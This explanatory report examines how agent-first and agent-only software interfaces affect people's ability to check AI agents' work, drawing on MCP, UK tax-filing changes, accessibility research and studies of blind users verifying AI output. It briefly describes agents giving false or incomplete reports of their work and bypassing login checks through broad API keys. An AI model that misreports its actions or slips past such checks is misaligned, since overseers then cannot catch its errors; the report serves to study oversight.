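# Agent-first interfaces and the human ability to check what agents do

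## What a human check on an agent consists of

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using software. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and adjusts the plan, repeating this until it finishes or needs an answer from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), an article by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an employee who hands over the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and files the claim through the employer's expense system. Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, counts a system as an agent only if, among other criteria, it can reliably make at least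 three calls to other software on its own and can change things there as well as read them.

The overseer is whoever has to find out whether an agent's work is right, and may be the user, an employee, an auditor or a regulator. Agents mostly work in services that people can open too, and much of what an overseer can do depends on this. A human path is any way for a person to see or do something in a service without going through an agent. Developers have begun to build services with agents in mind, and in those services a check that uses a human path lasts only as long as somebody maintains that path. Researchers do not seem to have tested directly what happens to such checks when a human path closes. The closest evidence comes from tax filing that only software can do, web accessibility, research on automation and skill, and studies of people reviewing agents.

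### Three ways an agent operates a service

An agent can use the screen made for people. It receives a screenshot, finds the right button, sends a click or keystrokes, and receives a new screenshot. Many applications have no programming interface or an incomplete one, and according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), screen use lets an agent use old and proprietary software without anyone building a special connection. For some time, agents did this badly. In the original study of OSWorld, a test of 369 computer tasks, the best agent completed less than 12.2% and people completed 72.4%.

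An agent can also use an application programming interface (API), a set of commands through which one program operates another. To make a payment, the agent sends a short message with the name of the operation and the values, instead of looking for a payment form, and gets a structured reply. A command line, where the commands are typed text, serves much the same purpose. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *CLI statt API* that Cloudflare, Stripe and GitHub are rebuilding their command lines for agents.

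APIs differ between services, so each new connection used to need custom work. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* cited this as the reason for a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the company published in 2024 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. A service that supports MCP runs a server that offers "tools". The agent's program requests the list of tools, each of which has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model picks a tool, the program sends the call, and the server returns text or data. The current MCP specification, *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a person selecting them. Staufer and colleagues found MCP support in 20 of the 30 agents they studied at the end of 2025.

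An agent that works through the screen uses the same form a person would use and sees roughly what a person would see. A call through an API or an MCP tool produces no picture for the overseer unless a developer adds one.

### One wrong payment and three checks

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, with an accounts clerk as the overseer. An invoice arrives for 1,000. The agent reads it, enters 10,000 in the payment service, and reports that it has paid the invoice.

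The clerk can redo the task independently and then compare the results. The clerk takes the invoice, prepares the payment without looking at the agent's version, gets 1,000, and sees that the agent's figure is different. This check can catch nearly any kind of mistake, including a misreading of the invoice, but it requires a service that lets a person prepare payments by hand and a clerk who still knows how to do the whole job. The service also needs a draft mode or a test copy, because completing the payment would pay the supplier twice. Redoing works less well where a task has several acceptable answers, since a difference between two reports or two travel plans does not show that either is wrong.

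Direct inspection takes less work. The clerk opens the payment service, finds the payment and reads the amount there rather than in the agent's report. The service must provide a view that does not pass through the agent and that shows the amount the agent actually set. The clerk must also know where to look and what the amount should have been, which in practice means having the invoice. If the supplier's system sends its invoices straight to the agent as data, the clerk can read 10,000 on the payment page and have nothing to compare it with.

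The clerk can also read the trace, the record of steps, reasons and screenshots that an agent system shows its user. This check doesn't rely on the payment service, so it is the most likely to keep working when a service changes. But it depends on what the agent's makers chose to record. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 10 gave a detailed trace of actions with visible reasoning and 6 gave only a summary of the reasoning. A summary such as "paid the supplier's invoice" would be true but useless to the clerk. Even a full trace can mislead a clerk who reads it carefully. If the agent misread the invoice at the start, the trace will show 10,000 at every step, and the clerk will notice the error only by going back to the invoice.

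A bank statement that reaches the clerk by a separate route is an independent record, meaning evidence that neither the agent nor its tools produced or could alter. The payment page comes close to this because it belongs to the service, unlike the trace, which comes from the agent or its tools.

### From human-only services to agent-only ones

The kind of service the agent was using largely determines how many of these checks the clerk can carry out. Services can be ranked roughly by how many they allow.

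| Service | Route for people | Route for agents | What the clerk can do about the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Complete | None of its own, so an agent uses the screen | Open the same page the agent used |
| Dual | Complete | Complete | Open the payment page, which ought to match what the agent was given |
| Agent-first | Partial, late, or kept for exceptions | Complete | Perhaps find the payment, but not its details or a way to reverse it |
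| Agent-only | None that works | Complete | Ask an agent |

A single service can sit at several points at once, for different capabilities. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) uses the term "human-facing capability" for something a user would recognise as worth having in itself, such as exporting a video, but not clicking the export button. The clerk's question is then whether the service still lets a person see the amount of a past payment. A service may keep that capability and drop the ability to correct the payment, or the other way round.

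Many of the people designing for agents intend to keep a human interface alongside the agent's. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a layer that converts an operating system's existing accessibility information into a form agents can read, and presents the agent's interface as running parallel to the human one, not replacing it. Montani's *Agent UX* (2026) describes building a product that has to work for both people and agents. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) also accepts that many systems must serve both, but expects screens often to become secondary, kept for supervision, debugging and exceptions. If this happens, overseers will be the main users of the part of the product that matters least to its makers. Some services have already started to make their screens secondary.

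### Why developers want interfaces for agents

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, a position paper by Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), is the fullest early statement of the case for agent-first interfaces. It argues that researchers have been training agents to cope with interfaces designed for people. Screenshots are compact but leave things out, such as the contents of a closed dropdown menu. The page's underlying code, the DOM, contains most of what an agent needs, but mixed with a lot of material that only serves to draw the page. The DOM can exceed a million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and its owner pays for). At 2 dollars per million tokens, an agent that reads that much at each of 20 steps would cost about 40 dollars.

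Ordinary web APIs avoid both problems but have others. They usually offer far fewer actions than the page does, often cannot do something as simple as sorting a list of products, and reject requests that come too fast. An agent that calls a site's internal API with a key that has broad permissions may also bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that would have stopped it on the page.

Their remedy is an "agentic web interface", for which they give six principles and deliberately no prototype. It should follow a common standard, be human-centric (preserving people's agency, safety and privacy), and be safe against malicious agents and content. It should give the agent an efficient representation of the site, with everything the task needs and nothing else. It should also be cheap to host and easy for developers to build and maintain. In their view, MCP does not meet this description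 because it passes messages without keeping track of where the agent is in a site. The July 2026 version goes further by dropping sessions altogether, so every request stands alone (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A shopping tool can return a basket number, which the model then has to include in later calls. If the service had no page listing open baskets, a person who wanted to inspect one would need to get its number from the agent.

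The proposal does not require sites to remove the interface that people use. Lù and colleagues want queues for agents partly so that sites stay fast for people. But they make it optional to keep the agent's interface consistent with the page that people see, saying that developers "can decide" to build the translation between the two. The principle about efficient representation also makes oversight a little harder, because information that an agent does not need to pay an invoice may be what a clerk needs to check the payment.

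Part of the 2025 argument has weakened because agents no longer do badly on screens. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same 440 desktop tasks, limiting some to the screen and others to a prepared set of commands. The best screen agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, averaging about 456 seconds per task, while the best command-line agent completed 48.2%, averaging about 188 seconds. Adding missing commands raised the command-line agent's success rate to 69.3%, but the researchers identified those commands using the test's own answer checks, so that figure is closer to an upper bound than to a fair score. In *OpenComputer* (2026), the source of many of the tasks, screen agents also succeeded more often and the command-line agent finished sooner.

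The results are mixed. In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026), command-line agents led screen agents by 27 to 47 points on 45 phone tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks that favour the command line. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) compared the two routes with the same model on navigation and image-marking tasks and found them within four points of each other. It also cites tests by the company NeoCognition in which the strongest agents do at least as well through the screen as through APIs.

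Capable agents no longer seem to need a separate interface just to get the work done. The remaining reasons to build one are mostly speed and cost, which are good commercial reasons. Interface design still matters a great deal. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) presents a test of 255 tasks that holds the agent and the model fixed and varies only the interface, and it traces much of the trouble agents have with desktop software to interfaces that fit them poorly. A company that neglects its human interface will probably do so because the agent interface is faster and cheaper to run, so keeping the human one is a choice that somebody has to pay for.

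### Pausing an agent and seeing what it did

Under their human-centric principle, Lù and colleagues ask that a person be able to pause an agent in the middle of a task and steer it by changing the request. Products do not always allow this. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of 30 agents, while two of the five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to step in once a task was running. The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a tool call and that the agent's program show the inputs before sending them.

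In the invoice case this could well save the money, because a clerk who is asked to approve a payment of 10,000 may remember the invoice and refuse. It may also fail, because people who see dozens of such prompts sometimes stop reading them, as Anthropic acknowledges. But if the clerk approves, or pauses the agent a minute later, the prompt has shown only what the agent was about to request, and the clerk still doesn't know what the payment service did. Without a payment page, the clerk can only ask the agent, which is the system whose work is in doubt.

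Building the check into the tool does not solve this problem. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a commercial system with 85 such tools. After a change, the tool rereads the record and compares it with what the agent intended. This would catch a payment service that garbled a correct instruction, but not the clerk's case. There the agent misread the invoice, intended to pay 10,000, and did pay 10,000, so the record would match the intention. Granados describes an optional MCP extension that lets a tool supply an interactive screen for the person. This is better because the clerk would see the service's own record. But the screen still arrives through the agent's program, and it exists only if the service's developers built it and that program can display it.

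The clerk's check can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. The page may be gone because the company behind the payment service has shut it and left only the interface for agents. The page may still exist but not show what the clerk needs, for example because it lists the payment as "sent" with no amount, or displays a copy of the records that is a day old. Or the page may correctly show 10,000, but the clerk has not handled an invoice in three years and no longer knows which of the two totals on it is the one to pay. These failures need different remedies. Restoring a missing page does not help a clerk who cannot read the invoice and needs training. A successful login rules out only the first failure, and only for the pages the clerk then manages to open.

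## Finding out which human paths a service still has

An overseer needs a list of the service's human paths to know which checks are possible. The list should cover each function separately, because companies often close one part of a service to people and leave the others open.

### Making the list

The payment service's functions include paying a supplier and changing a supplier's bank details. The overseer picks the functions where a mistake would do real harm and asks four questions about each. Can a person read the current state without an agent? Can a person carry out the function? Can a person reverse it? Can a person export the records of past activity?

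The human paths available depend on who is checking. The operating company's staff may keep an internal screen long after customers lose theirs. The clerk, as a user with no payment page, might still phone and ask someone to read out the amount. An outside auditor often has no login and works from exports, or from whatever the user is willing to show. A service with a good payment page but no export may therefore suit the clerk and still be useless to the auditor.

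Comparing the agent's list of operations with the menus on the screen is safer than relying on help pages, which describe what the company means to offer. A program can request the list of tools from an MCP server, so the comparison need not take long. Any operation with no counterpart on the screen is a function that only software can use. In 2025, as Lù and colleagues noted, APIs usually lacked functions that were available on the screen.

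Each entry should give the route, who runs it, any conditions on using it, and its closing date if it has one. The overseer should also note which other companies the route depends on, because two routes that rely on the same supplier will both fail if that supplier does. An entry shows only that a route exists, so someone still has to test whether a person can get through it.

### The closure of a free tax service

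In 2026 the British government closed a human path that many small companies relied on, and it published enough information about the closure to fill in such a list. A UK company sends its annual accounts to Companies House, which keeps the public register of companies, and its tax return to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. From 2011 the two bodies ran a free website where a company could file both, according to *Joint HMRC/Companies House filing service to close* (Menzies, 2025), written for members of the accountancy body ICAS.

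The website was for companies with simple affairs and no tax adviser. HMRC's online filing guidance, *COM60040*, gives a turnover limit of £632,000 a year and many exclusions, including companies that belong to a group or need an audit. There seems to be no official count of users, but *HMRC CATO closed*, a guide by the filing software seller DataTracks, estimates that there were about 350,000. That would be about 11% of the 3.2 million businesses that file company tax returns.

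The website closed on 31 March 2026. Companies now need commercial software to file a tax return, according to the government guidance *Filing company accounts and tax returns* (2025). HMRC accepts a paper return only from a company that has a reasonable excuse or wants to file in Welsh, and DataTracks warns that not having software is not a reasonable excuse. A few companies are exempt from filing online, such as insolvent ones and those run entirely by members of a religious society whose beliefs rule out electronic communication.

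Other routes stayed open. A company can still file its accounts on the Companies House website or on paper. Both routes close for accounts on 1 April 2028, but the website will still take other filings, such as a change of director, according to Companies House's *Using software to file your company's information*. A company can also pay a tax adviser to file for it. Before the closure, the software vendor TinyTax told its customers in *Download Your CT600 History from HMRC* that the HMRC online account would still show the company's tax balance and take payments. DataTracks notes that many people thought the closure had also ended free filing with Companies House. Listing the open routes for each function prevents this kind of mistake.

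Users also lost access to their old returns. Before the service closed, *Closure of the service to file your company accounts and tax return* told them to download at least the last three years of returns, in case HMRC carried out a compliance check or a new tax adviser asked to see them. Anyone who missed the deadline has to request copies from HMRC or Companies House.

For the company tax return, the finished list looks like this:

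| Can a person... | Company director (user) | HMRC staff (operator) | Outside accountant (auditor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current state? | Tax balance in the HMRC account; the return in the commercial software | Yes | Accounts on the public register; the return only from the company |
| File a return? | Through commercial software; on paper in limited cases | Can process a paper return | Only if the company hires the accountant as its tax adviser |
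| Correct a return? | Through software, by letter or on paper | Can process a correction | Only as the company's tax adviser |
| Export past returns? | New ones if the software allows it; old ones from the closed website only on request | Can supply copies | Only copies the company kept |

The accountant's view covers less than it appears to, because small companies can leave the profit and loss account out of what they file at Companies House. The government had planned to end this in April 2028 but has paused the change, according to Companies House's *Changes to accounts*. The DataTracks guide still lists the paused rule as an upcoming requirement, which is a good reason to fill in the table from the operator's own pages and date each entry.

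The director may also have fewer ways to correct a return. In its consultation *Modernising and standardising company tax returns* (2026), HMRC proposed requiring companies to send corrections online from April 2027, with some exceptions. About 95% of corrections already arrive online. Tax Adviser's *Modernising and standardising company tax returns* (2026) reported that the Association of Taxation Technicians asked HMRC to find out, before making the change, why the other 5% come on paper.

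A director still enters the figures in the commercial software, reads the result on a screen and sends the return, so this case shows dependence on an intermediary, not on AI. It does resemble an agent-only service in that HMRC no longer offers its own screen for filing the return. The director sees the return as the vendor's program displays it, and has few other ways to notice if the program sends HMRC something different.

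### Official reasons, prices and faulty software

HMRC's guidance gave two main reasons for the closure: the old website did not meet modern digital standards or recent changes to company law, and commercial products had improved since 2011 and now offered better validation, tax support and reminders. Companies House's *The online accounts and Company Tax Return service is closing* (2025) also called the website outdated and linked the closure to new measures against economic crime. The Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025), in *Small Businesses*, was asked in a parliamentary question how much public money the closure would save, and gave no figure. He said the closure would help HMRC prevent abuse and close the small business tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid, which HMRC put at £14.7 billion for 2023–24.

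The government expected software providers to offer a free replacement. In *Changes to accounts, part 1* (2023), a Companies House blog post on the later move to software-only accounts, the registrar noted that over 65% of companies already filed by software. In the comments, staff assured readers that smaller companies would have free options. One reader asked whether a company that existed only to own the freehold of a building would really have to buy software to report each year that it was still dormant. In May 2025 staff added a correction saying that, after talking to software providers, they now understood that free options were not available as they had expected, although cheap ones were. One vendor, Easy Digital Filing, advertises a set of accounts for £30 plus VAT.

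The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which speaks for taxpayers who have no adviser, had anticipated this and asked HMRC to keep the free website even after commercial products became available (LITRG, 2021). An overseer should leave a replacement off the list until someone has built it.

There is less evidence on errors, but the most worrying evidence comes from HMRC. In its consultation, published three weeks before the closure, HMRC acknowledged that some software suppliers "have fallen short" and that substandard products do not file a correct return. It said that businesses with no tax adviser can be particularly at risk because they rely on their software. These were the businesses that the free website had served. HMRC did not estimate how many returns are wrong for this reason.

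HMRC proposed to publish a list of approved software products and give each one a secret key. It could cancel the key to block returns from a product that repeatedly failed the standard. Approval would cover format and labelling but would not guarantee that the tax is right. HMRC also wants the software to lock the machine-readable labels on each figure so users cannot change them to hide something. An honest director who spotted a wrong label would presumably have to ask the vendor to fix it.

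Tax Adviser reported that two professional bodies for tax advisers objected to the blocking plan because it could hurt taxpayers who had done nothing wrong, and that HMRC paused its joint design work with the industry over the summer. A director who uses a blocked product would have to buy another or hire an adviser. A human path that depends on a supplier can close because of the supplier's mistakes, even if the operator wants to keep it open.

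### What Making Tax Digital measured

Making Tax Digital is HMRC's broader programme to have taxpayers keep digital records and report through software. It has covered value added tax (VAT) since April 2019 for businesses with a turnover of at least £85,000, and since April 2022 for smaller ones. It offers much better data than the 2026 closure. Software must transfer the figures between programs, and nobody may copy and paste them. This removes typing errors, but also a moment when a person would have looked at the numbers.

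To measure the effect, HMRC compared businesses that joined a pilot early with similar businesses that did not, before and after the first group joined. HMRC's *Making Tax Digital for VAT final evaluation* (2025) reports that joining raised the tax due by about 0.9% (£57 a quarter) for the larger businesses and 2.2% (£19 a quarter) for the smaller ones. HMRC interprets this as a fall in errors, reasoning that mistakes in the taxpayer's favour outweigh those in HMRC's favour, so fewer mistakes should mean more tax.

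That is plausible, but the comparison measured tax, not mistakes. Software that wrongly left out some deductible purchases would also raise revenue. The pilot businesses had also volunteered, and they may have differed from the others in ways HMRC could not match for, such as by hiring a bookkeeper in the same year.

The evaluation's survey results are consistent with the revenue figures. Of the businesses that had to join in 2019, 67% said the programme had reduced the scope for mistakes in at least one way, as did 76% of those that joined in 2022. The share keeping their VAT records continuously up to date rose from 38% to 48% in the 2019 group, which should make checking easier. In the same group, 53% felt more confident that their tax was right, compared with 27% of the 2022 group. More than half of each group had extra costs, and 23% of the 2022 group thought the costs outweighed the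 benefits.

The evaluation did not test whether businesses could still spot their software's mistakes. A business may feel more confident because the software is accurate or because it has stopped looking, and the survey answers don't show which. About 14% of the 2019 group and 26% of the 2022 group kept a calculation of their own and used "bridging" software, which takes figures from something like a spreadsheet and sends them to HMRC. These businesses can at least compare the spreadsheet with the return.

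The programme reached income tax on 6 April 2026, starting with people who have more than £50,000 a year from self-employment and property. Wyle's *Am I in Making Tax Digital yet?* gives the later thresholds as £30,000 in 2027 and £20,000 in 2028. These taxpayers use software to add up their income and expenses every three months, and they send the totals to HMRC. In August, 428,000 people, about half of the first group, missed the first deadline, according to The Datatech Times' *Making Tax Digital* (2026), which drew on a company's announcement of HMRC data. HMRC is giving no penalty points for late updates in this first year, so many may have missed the deadline because they didn't bother, not because they couldn't cope with the software.

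The number of people with an exemption would be more useful here, because it would show how many cannot use the software route at all, but HMRC does not seem to have published it. HMRC estimates that the programme will cost £4.3 billion over its lifetime, of which taxpayers will bear £2.9 billion, against benefits of £6.2 billion. Tax Adviser's *LITRG* (2025) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group still wants HMRC to provide free software itself, as it does for the existing income tax return.

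### Salesforce and the optional browser

The British changes put software between people and the state, but nobody designed them for AI agents. On 15 April 2026, Salesforce, which sells software for tracking customers, sales and complaints, announced a product that is meant for agents, called Headless 360. "Headless" is the industry term for software that works without a screen of its own. The announcement opens with co-founder Parker Harris asking, "Why should you ever log into Salesforce again?" Salesforce (2026) says everything on its platform is now available as an API, an MCP tool or a typed command, and that agents can use all of it.

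The headline "No Browser Required" means that the browser is now optional, not that it has been removed. *Salesforce Headless 360 kills the browser and opens everything to AI agents* (PPC Land, 2026) reports the same thing despite its title, saying only that the browser is no longer the mandatory interface. An overseer who had listed the human paths in Salesforce before the announcement would not have had to remove any of them.

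Salesforce says its first web API dates back more than 27 years, so software has long had a way into the platform. The claim that agents can use every function is new. If that is true, the gap that Lù and colleagues described has closed for this product, but the opposite gap could open if Salesforce adds a function that has a tool for agents and no screen for people. An overseer would notice this only by comparing the tools and menus again after each major release.

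### How common agent-only services are

Nobody seems to have counted how many services are agent-first or agent-only. It is hard to find clear examples of services launched in 2026 with no human interface, but there may be more than the public record suggests, because a small API sold only to developers of agents would attract little notice. In the better-documented cases, such as Salesforce and the rebuilt command lines at Stripe and GitHub, the company improves the route for agents and keeps the one for humans.

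Functions that only software can use are older and easier to find than agent-only services. Filing software sends accounts to Companies House through a gateway built for programs, and VAT software submits returns to HMRC through an API. In both cases, a person normally uses the software through the vendor's screen. The evidence so far supports calling agent-first design a trend among companies that sell business software, but it does not show that agent-only services are common.

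### Whether screens will last

Salesforce gives commercial reasons for moving away from screens. It says that for 25 years, customer service workers opened a console, clicked into a case and updated the status by hand. An agent can do the same with one call. Once agents do most of this work, the company has to maintain a console that few people open. One customer, Andrew Russo of BACA Systems, says on Salesforce's product page that his teams now work in the tools they use every day, while Salesforce runs in the background. Companies House staff gave a similar reason for closing web filing, telling a small business owner that separate systems for different types of accounts were becoming less practical to maintain.

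These arguments are mostly about doing the work rather than checking it. Russo's teams presumably still look at a screen, but it belongs to another program and shows whatever that program requested from Salesforce. Wang and colleagues expect people to keep using screens for supervision. From 2028, Companies House will require accounts that combine machine-readable labels with an ordinary web page, so people and computers can read the same file. Owners of older software also have little reason to replace screens that agents can already use.

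Screens for reading records therefore seem likely to outlast screens for taking action. A company saves money when it stops maintaining forms that only agents fill in, but it has less reason to stop people from looking at the results. However, people often read and act on the same web page. When the British government closed its filing website, users lost their old returns along with the forms. The government could have moved filing to commercial software and kept the returns viewable. An overseer who hears that a service is moving to agents should export the old records before the page that holds them closes.

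## Testing whether a person can still use the human path

A payment page can load and accept the clerk's password but still be useless for checking a payment. The amount may be in an unlabeled box or behind a button that doesn't work. Disabled people have had to use pages like this since the early web, so research on web accessibility offers the best evidence of what happens when a human path exists but nobody maintains it.

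### What a screen reader gets from a page

A screen reader is a program that speaks the contents of a screen or sends them to a braille display. Users move through a page one item at a time, mostly by keyboard. The program works from the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that gives each element a role (such as button or text field), a name and a state.

On a well-built payment page, the accessibility tree contains a text field named "Amount" with the value 10,000. If the developer forgot to attach the name to the field, a sighted clerk can still see the word "Amount" printed beside the box. A blind clerk who tabs through the form may hear only that a text field contains 10,000, which could be the amount, an account balance or an invoice number.

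Many agents read the same accessibility tree. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that combine screenshots with the page's code or its accessibility tree. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) warns that the tree may lag behind the screen on sites that load content as the user scrolls or opens menus. Some sites also send different pages to different visitors, but the tree can lag even when every visitor gets the same page.

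### Barriers on a million home pages

Every year the accessibility organisation WebAIM runs an automatic checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the million most popular websites. WAVE examines each page after its scripts and styles have loaded, and counts faults that noticeably affect users and almost certainly break the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard. The averages below come from WebAIM (2022, 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026), and further details for 2026 come from Lancaster and Cutmore (2026), in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*.

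| Year | Detected errors per home page | Pages with at least one detected WCAG failure | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50.8 | 96.8% | 955 |
| 2023 | 50.0 | 96.3% | 1,050 |
| 2024 | 56.8 | 95.9% | 1,173 |
| 2025 | 51 | 94.8% | 1,257 |
| 2026 | 56.1 | 95.9% | 1,437 |

The number of page elements grew about 14% from WebAIM's published figure for 2025. Lancaster and Cutmore report one-year growth of 22.5%, but that is the growth since 2024.

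The safest reading is that the number of errors per page has gone up and down since 2021 without getting clearly better, while pages have grown much larger. Several commentators instead presented the 2026 result as the end of a long run of progress. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) describes "six straight years" of small improvements, but the number of errors per page has never improved for that long. It rose by 2.1% in 2020, according to WebAIM (2020), and by 13.6% in 2024, though the 2024 rise is uncertain because WebAIM had switched to a different list of websites and added tests to WAVE that year. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) gives yearly figures showing that the share of failing pages did fall steadily, but only from 2020 to 2025.

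Six basic faults, including low-contrast text, buttons with no name and form fields with no label, account for 96% of the errors. In 2026 about a third of form fields had no proper label. These faults are well known and mostly easy to fix, so their persistence suggests that ease alone doesn't lead companies to remove a barrier. Regulation may help. In 2025, US government sites on .gov addresses averaged 19.6 errors, while shopping sites averaged 71.2.

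The series leaves out much of what an overseer needs to check. It covers only home pages, and the clerk's payment page requires a login. According to WebAIM's 2020 report, automatic tools can detect only 25% to 35% of possible WCAG failures, so a page with no detected errors may still be unusable. WAVE also cannot check whether the payment page shows the right amount.

There is also no evidence that agents caused the 2026 rise. Lancaster and Cutmore think AI is probably having an effect, but they are concerned about automated accessibility fixes and AI that writes web pages, not about agents that visit pages. They cite warnings from practitioners rather than measurements.

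### What happened to text-only pages

Some organisations used to deal with an inaccessible website by building a second, text-only version for disabled users. In the original standard for Section 508, the US law on accessible government technology, *§ 1194.22 Web-based Intranet and Internet information and applications* let federal agencies do this only when they could not comply in any other way. The text-only page had to offer equivalent information or functionality, and the agency had to update it whenever the main page changed.

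Experts came to distrust separate text-only pages. Guidance republished by the compliance website Corada discourages them because several documents are hard to update and service. *Are text-only websites an accessible alternative?*, from DO-IT, an accessibility centre at the University of Washington, describes such sites as "rarely maintained" and limited in what they can do. These are practitioners' judgments, and nobody seems to have measured how far the text-only pages fell behind. It's plausible that they did, because an organisation's staff and most of its customers use the main page and quickly notice when it breaks, while a mistake on the text-only page can last until one of its few users complains.

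The first version of WCAG, as Corada quotes it, required developers to update the equivalents of changing content when that content changed. WCAG 2.1 still allows an alternate version of an inaccessible page, but the alternate must itself meet the standard, provide all the same information and functionality, and be as up to date as the original. US rules for state and local governments allow alternates only where technical or legal limits make it impossible to make the main page accessible.

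In an agent-first service, the page for people is much like the old text-only page. Most of the traffic goes elsewhere, and a small group depends on a version that few of the developers use. An overseer negotiating with such a service could reuse the WCAG conditions almost word for word, asking that the page offer the same information and functions as the agent's interface and be updated at the same time. A promise to "keep a web page available" would not guarantee any of these.

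DO-IT also warns that many screen reader users have some sight or a learning disability and rely on visual cues that a text-only page removes. Similarly, a bare list of payments might satisfy an auditor's request but lack the layout that would have made a payment of 10,000 stand out among hundreds of smaller ones.

### How blind people check what AI tells them

A clerk with no usable page has to rely on what the agent reports. Many blind people are already in a similar position when an AI system describes a picture or operates a program for them. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a paper on 3D modelling by blind and low-vision makers, summarises research showing that they cannot independently confirm whether AI's visual output is accurate. The clerk's position is similar because the clerk also lacks access to the evidence, which can happen to anybody.

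For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people who regularly used apps that read text and describe objects. The participants checked the apps in four main ways. They tried them where they already knew the answer or where a mistake would do little harm. They used touch and sound, for example by shaking a can to tell beans from corn. For important matters they asked a sighted person they trusted, and they compared answers from several apps or devices.

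All four fail when the person has no other information to check the answer against. One participant's app read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of 1 October when the deadline was 10 January, and nothing about the answer sounded wrong. Another participant photographed a room with two apps. One identified a clock and the other a hat, so the participant could tell that at least one app was wrong, but not which one.

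People cannot report errors they did not notice, so interviews cannot show how many they miss. Hong and Kacorri measured this in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024). They gave 12 blind and low-vision people 15 grocery products and a phone app that named each product, sometimes wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and how sure they were. On average they caught 49% of the errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were certain or very certain 84% of the time.

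Practice made participants faster but did not significantly change the share of errors they caught. On a second round with the same products, they took 4.2 seconds per decision instead of 6.8. Eight of the 12 disagreed that finding errors was difficult. The products were chosen to make the task hard. For example, a can of cola and a can of diet cola feel the same. A wrong payment amount is also hard to spot, because it looks like any other amount.

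People can find more errors when they see more than one answer. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), Chen, Iyer and Pavel asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable statements in AI descriptions of images. With a single description, the group identified 7 false statements in total. It identified 42 with a list of nine descriptions from three models, and 63 with a version that showed where the descriptions disagreed.

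The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because nine descriptions contain more false statements to find than one. False alarms also rose, from 5 with one description to 17 with the list and 13 with the disagreements pointed out. The method works only when the models make different mistakes. The result for single descriptions is more worrying for the clerk, who normally gets one report from one agent. One participant trusted a description of a chart because it sounded factual and had no "perhaps" in it, although the chart was among the images with the most errors.

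### When the AI acts as well as describes

With agents, the user has to check an action as well as a description. Kodandaram and colleagues had eight blind people use an agent on their own computers for three weeks. The participants gave it 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, and the agent, which ran on GPT-5, fully completed 52.5% of them. Newer models would probably do better, but the kinds of failure matter more here than the rate. In one case the agent told the user that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins, although Word has one. A sighted user could have checked the menu, but someone who relied on the agent's answer would have had no reason to keep searching.

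An agent can also fail to mention a choice without reporting anything false. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied four blind and low-vision people who used a web agent for a week. One asked for the cheapest sparkling water. Several products had the same lowest price, and the agent chose one without mentioning that others had different flavours or better ratings. About 13% of the feasible requests involved several options like this. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026), a case study of one low-vision expert, the agent likewise picked a setting without telling him he had a choice.

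Peng and colleagues built an agent that pauses and asks the user when it detects such a choice. In a test, 10 blind and low-vision participants completed more tasks and made choices closer to their preferences. This is an improvement, but the user still learns only about the choices the agent detects.

People respond to these limits partly by deciding what to delegate. Some participants in the study by Kodandaram and colleagues would not use the agent for banking or passwords. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) rarely checked when an app read ordinary text to them, but wanted a sighted person or several tools to confirm a medication label. This is sensible, but a clerk whose employer has assigned payments to an agent can't make the same choice.

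None of these studies involved sighted employees checking business records, so we can't assume the 49% figure applies to them. The clerk has some advantages, such as the invoice and perhaps a bank statement. But a clerk who has just lost a payment page lacks the blind participants' years of practice at checking without seeing. It seems likely that clerks who cannot look at the evidence will also miss many errors and still feel sure of their judgments.

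### Whether agents will improve pages for people

Agents could also make the human path easier to use. If agents read the accessibility tree, an unlabelled button is a problem for them as well as for blind customers. A shop that wants agents to buy from it then has a commercial reason to label its buttons, which helps people who use screen readers.

Some agents do rely on accessibility information. The agent in Peng and colleagues' week-long study first simplified the page, using accessibility attributes such as role and name to identify the parts it could operate. If a developer left these attributes out, the agent might miss a button. LUMOS, which reuses an operating system's accessibility information, also depends on good structure.

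But agents can often manage without it. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60 everyday tasks. It completed 78.3% of them when it worked in its usual way, with screenshots and a mouse, and 41.7% when they restricted it to the keyboard to approximate how screen reader users work. A company should therefore not use an agent's successful run as a test of its human path, because a person who uses a keyboard may not be able to get through the same page. As agents get better at reading screenshots, they also need labels less.

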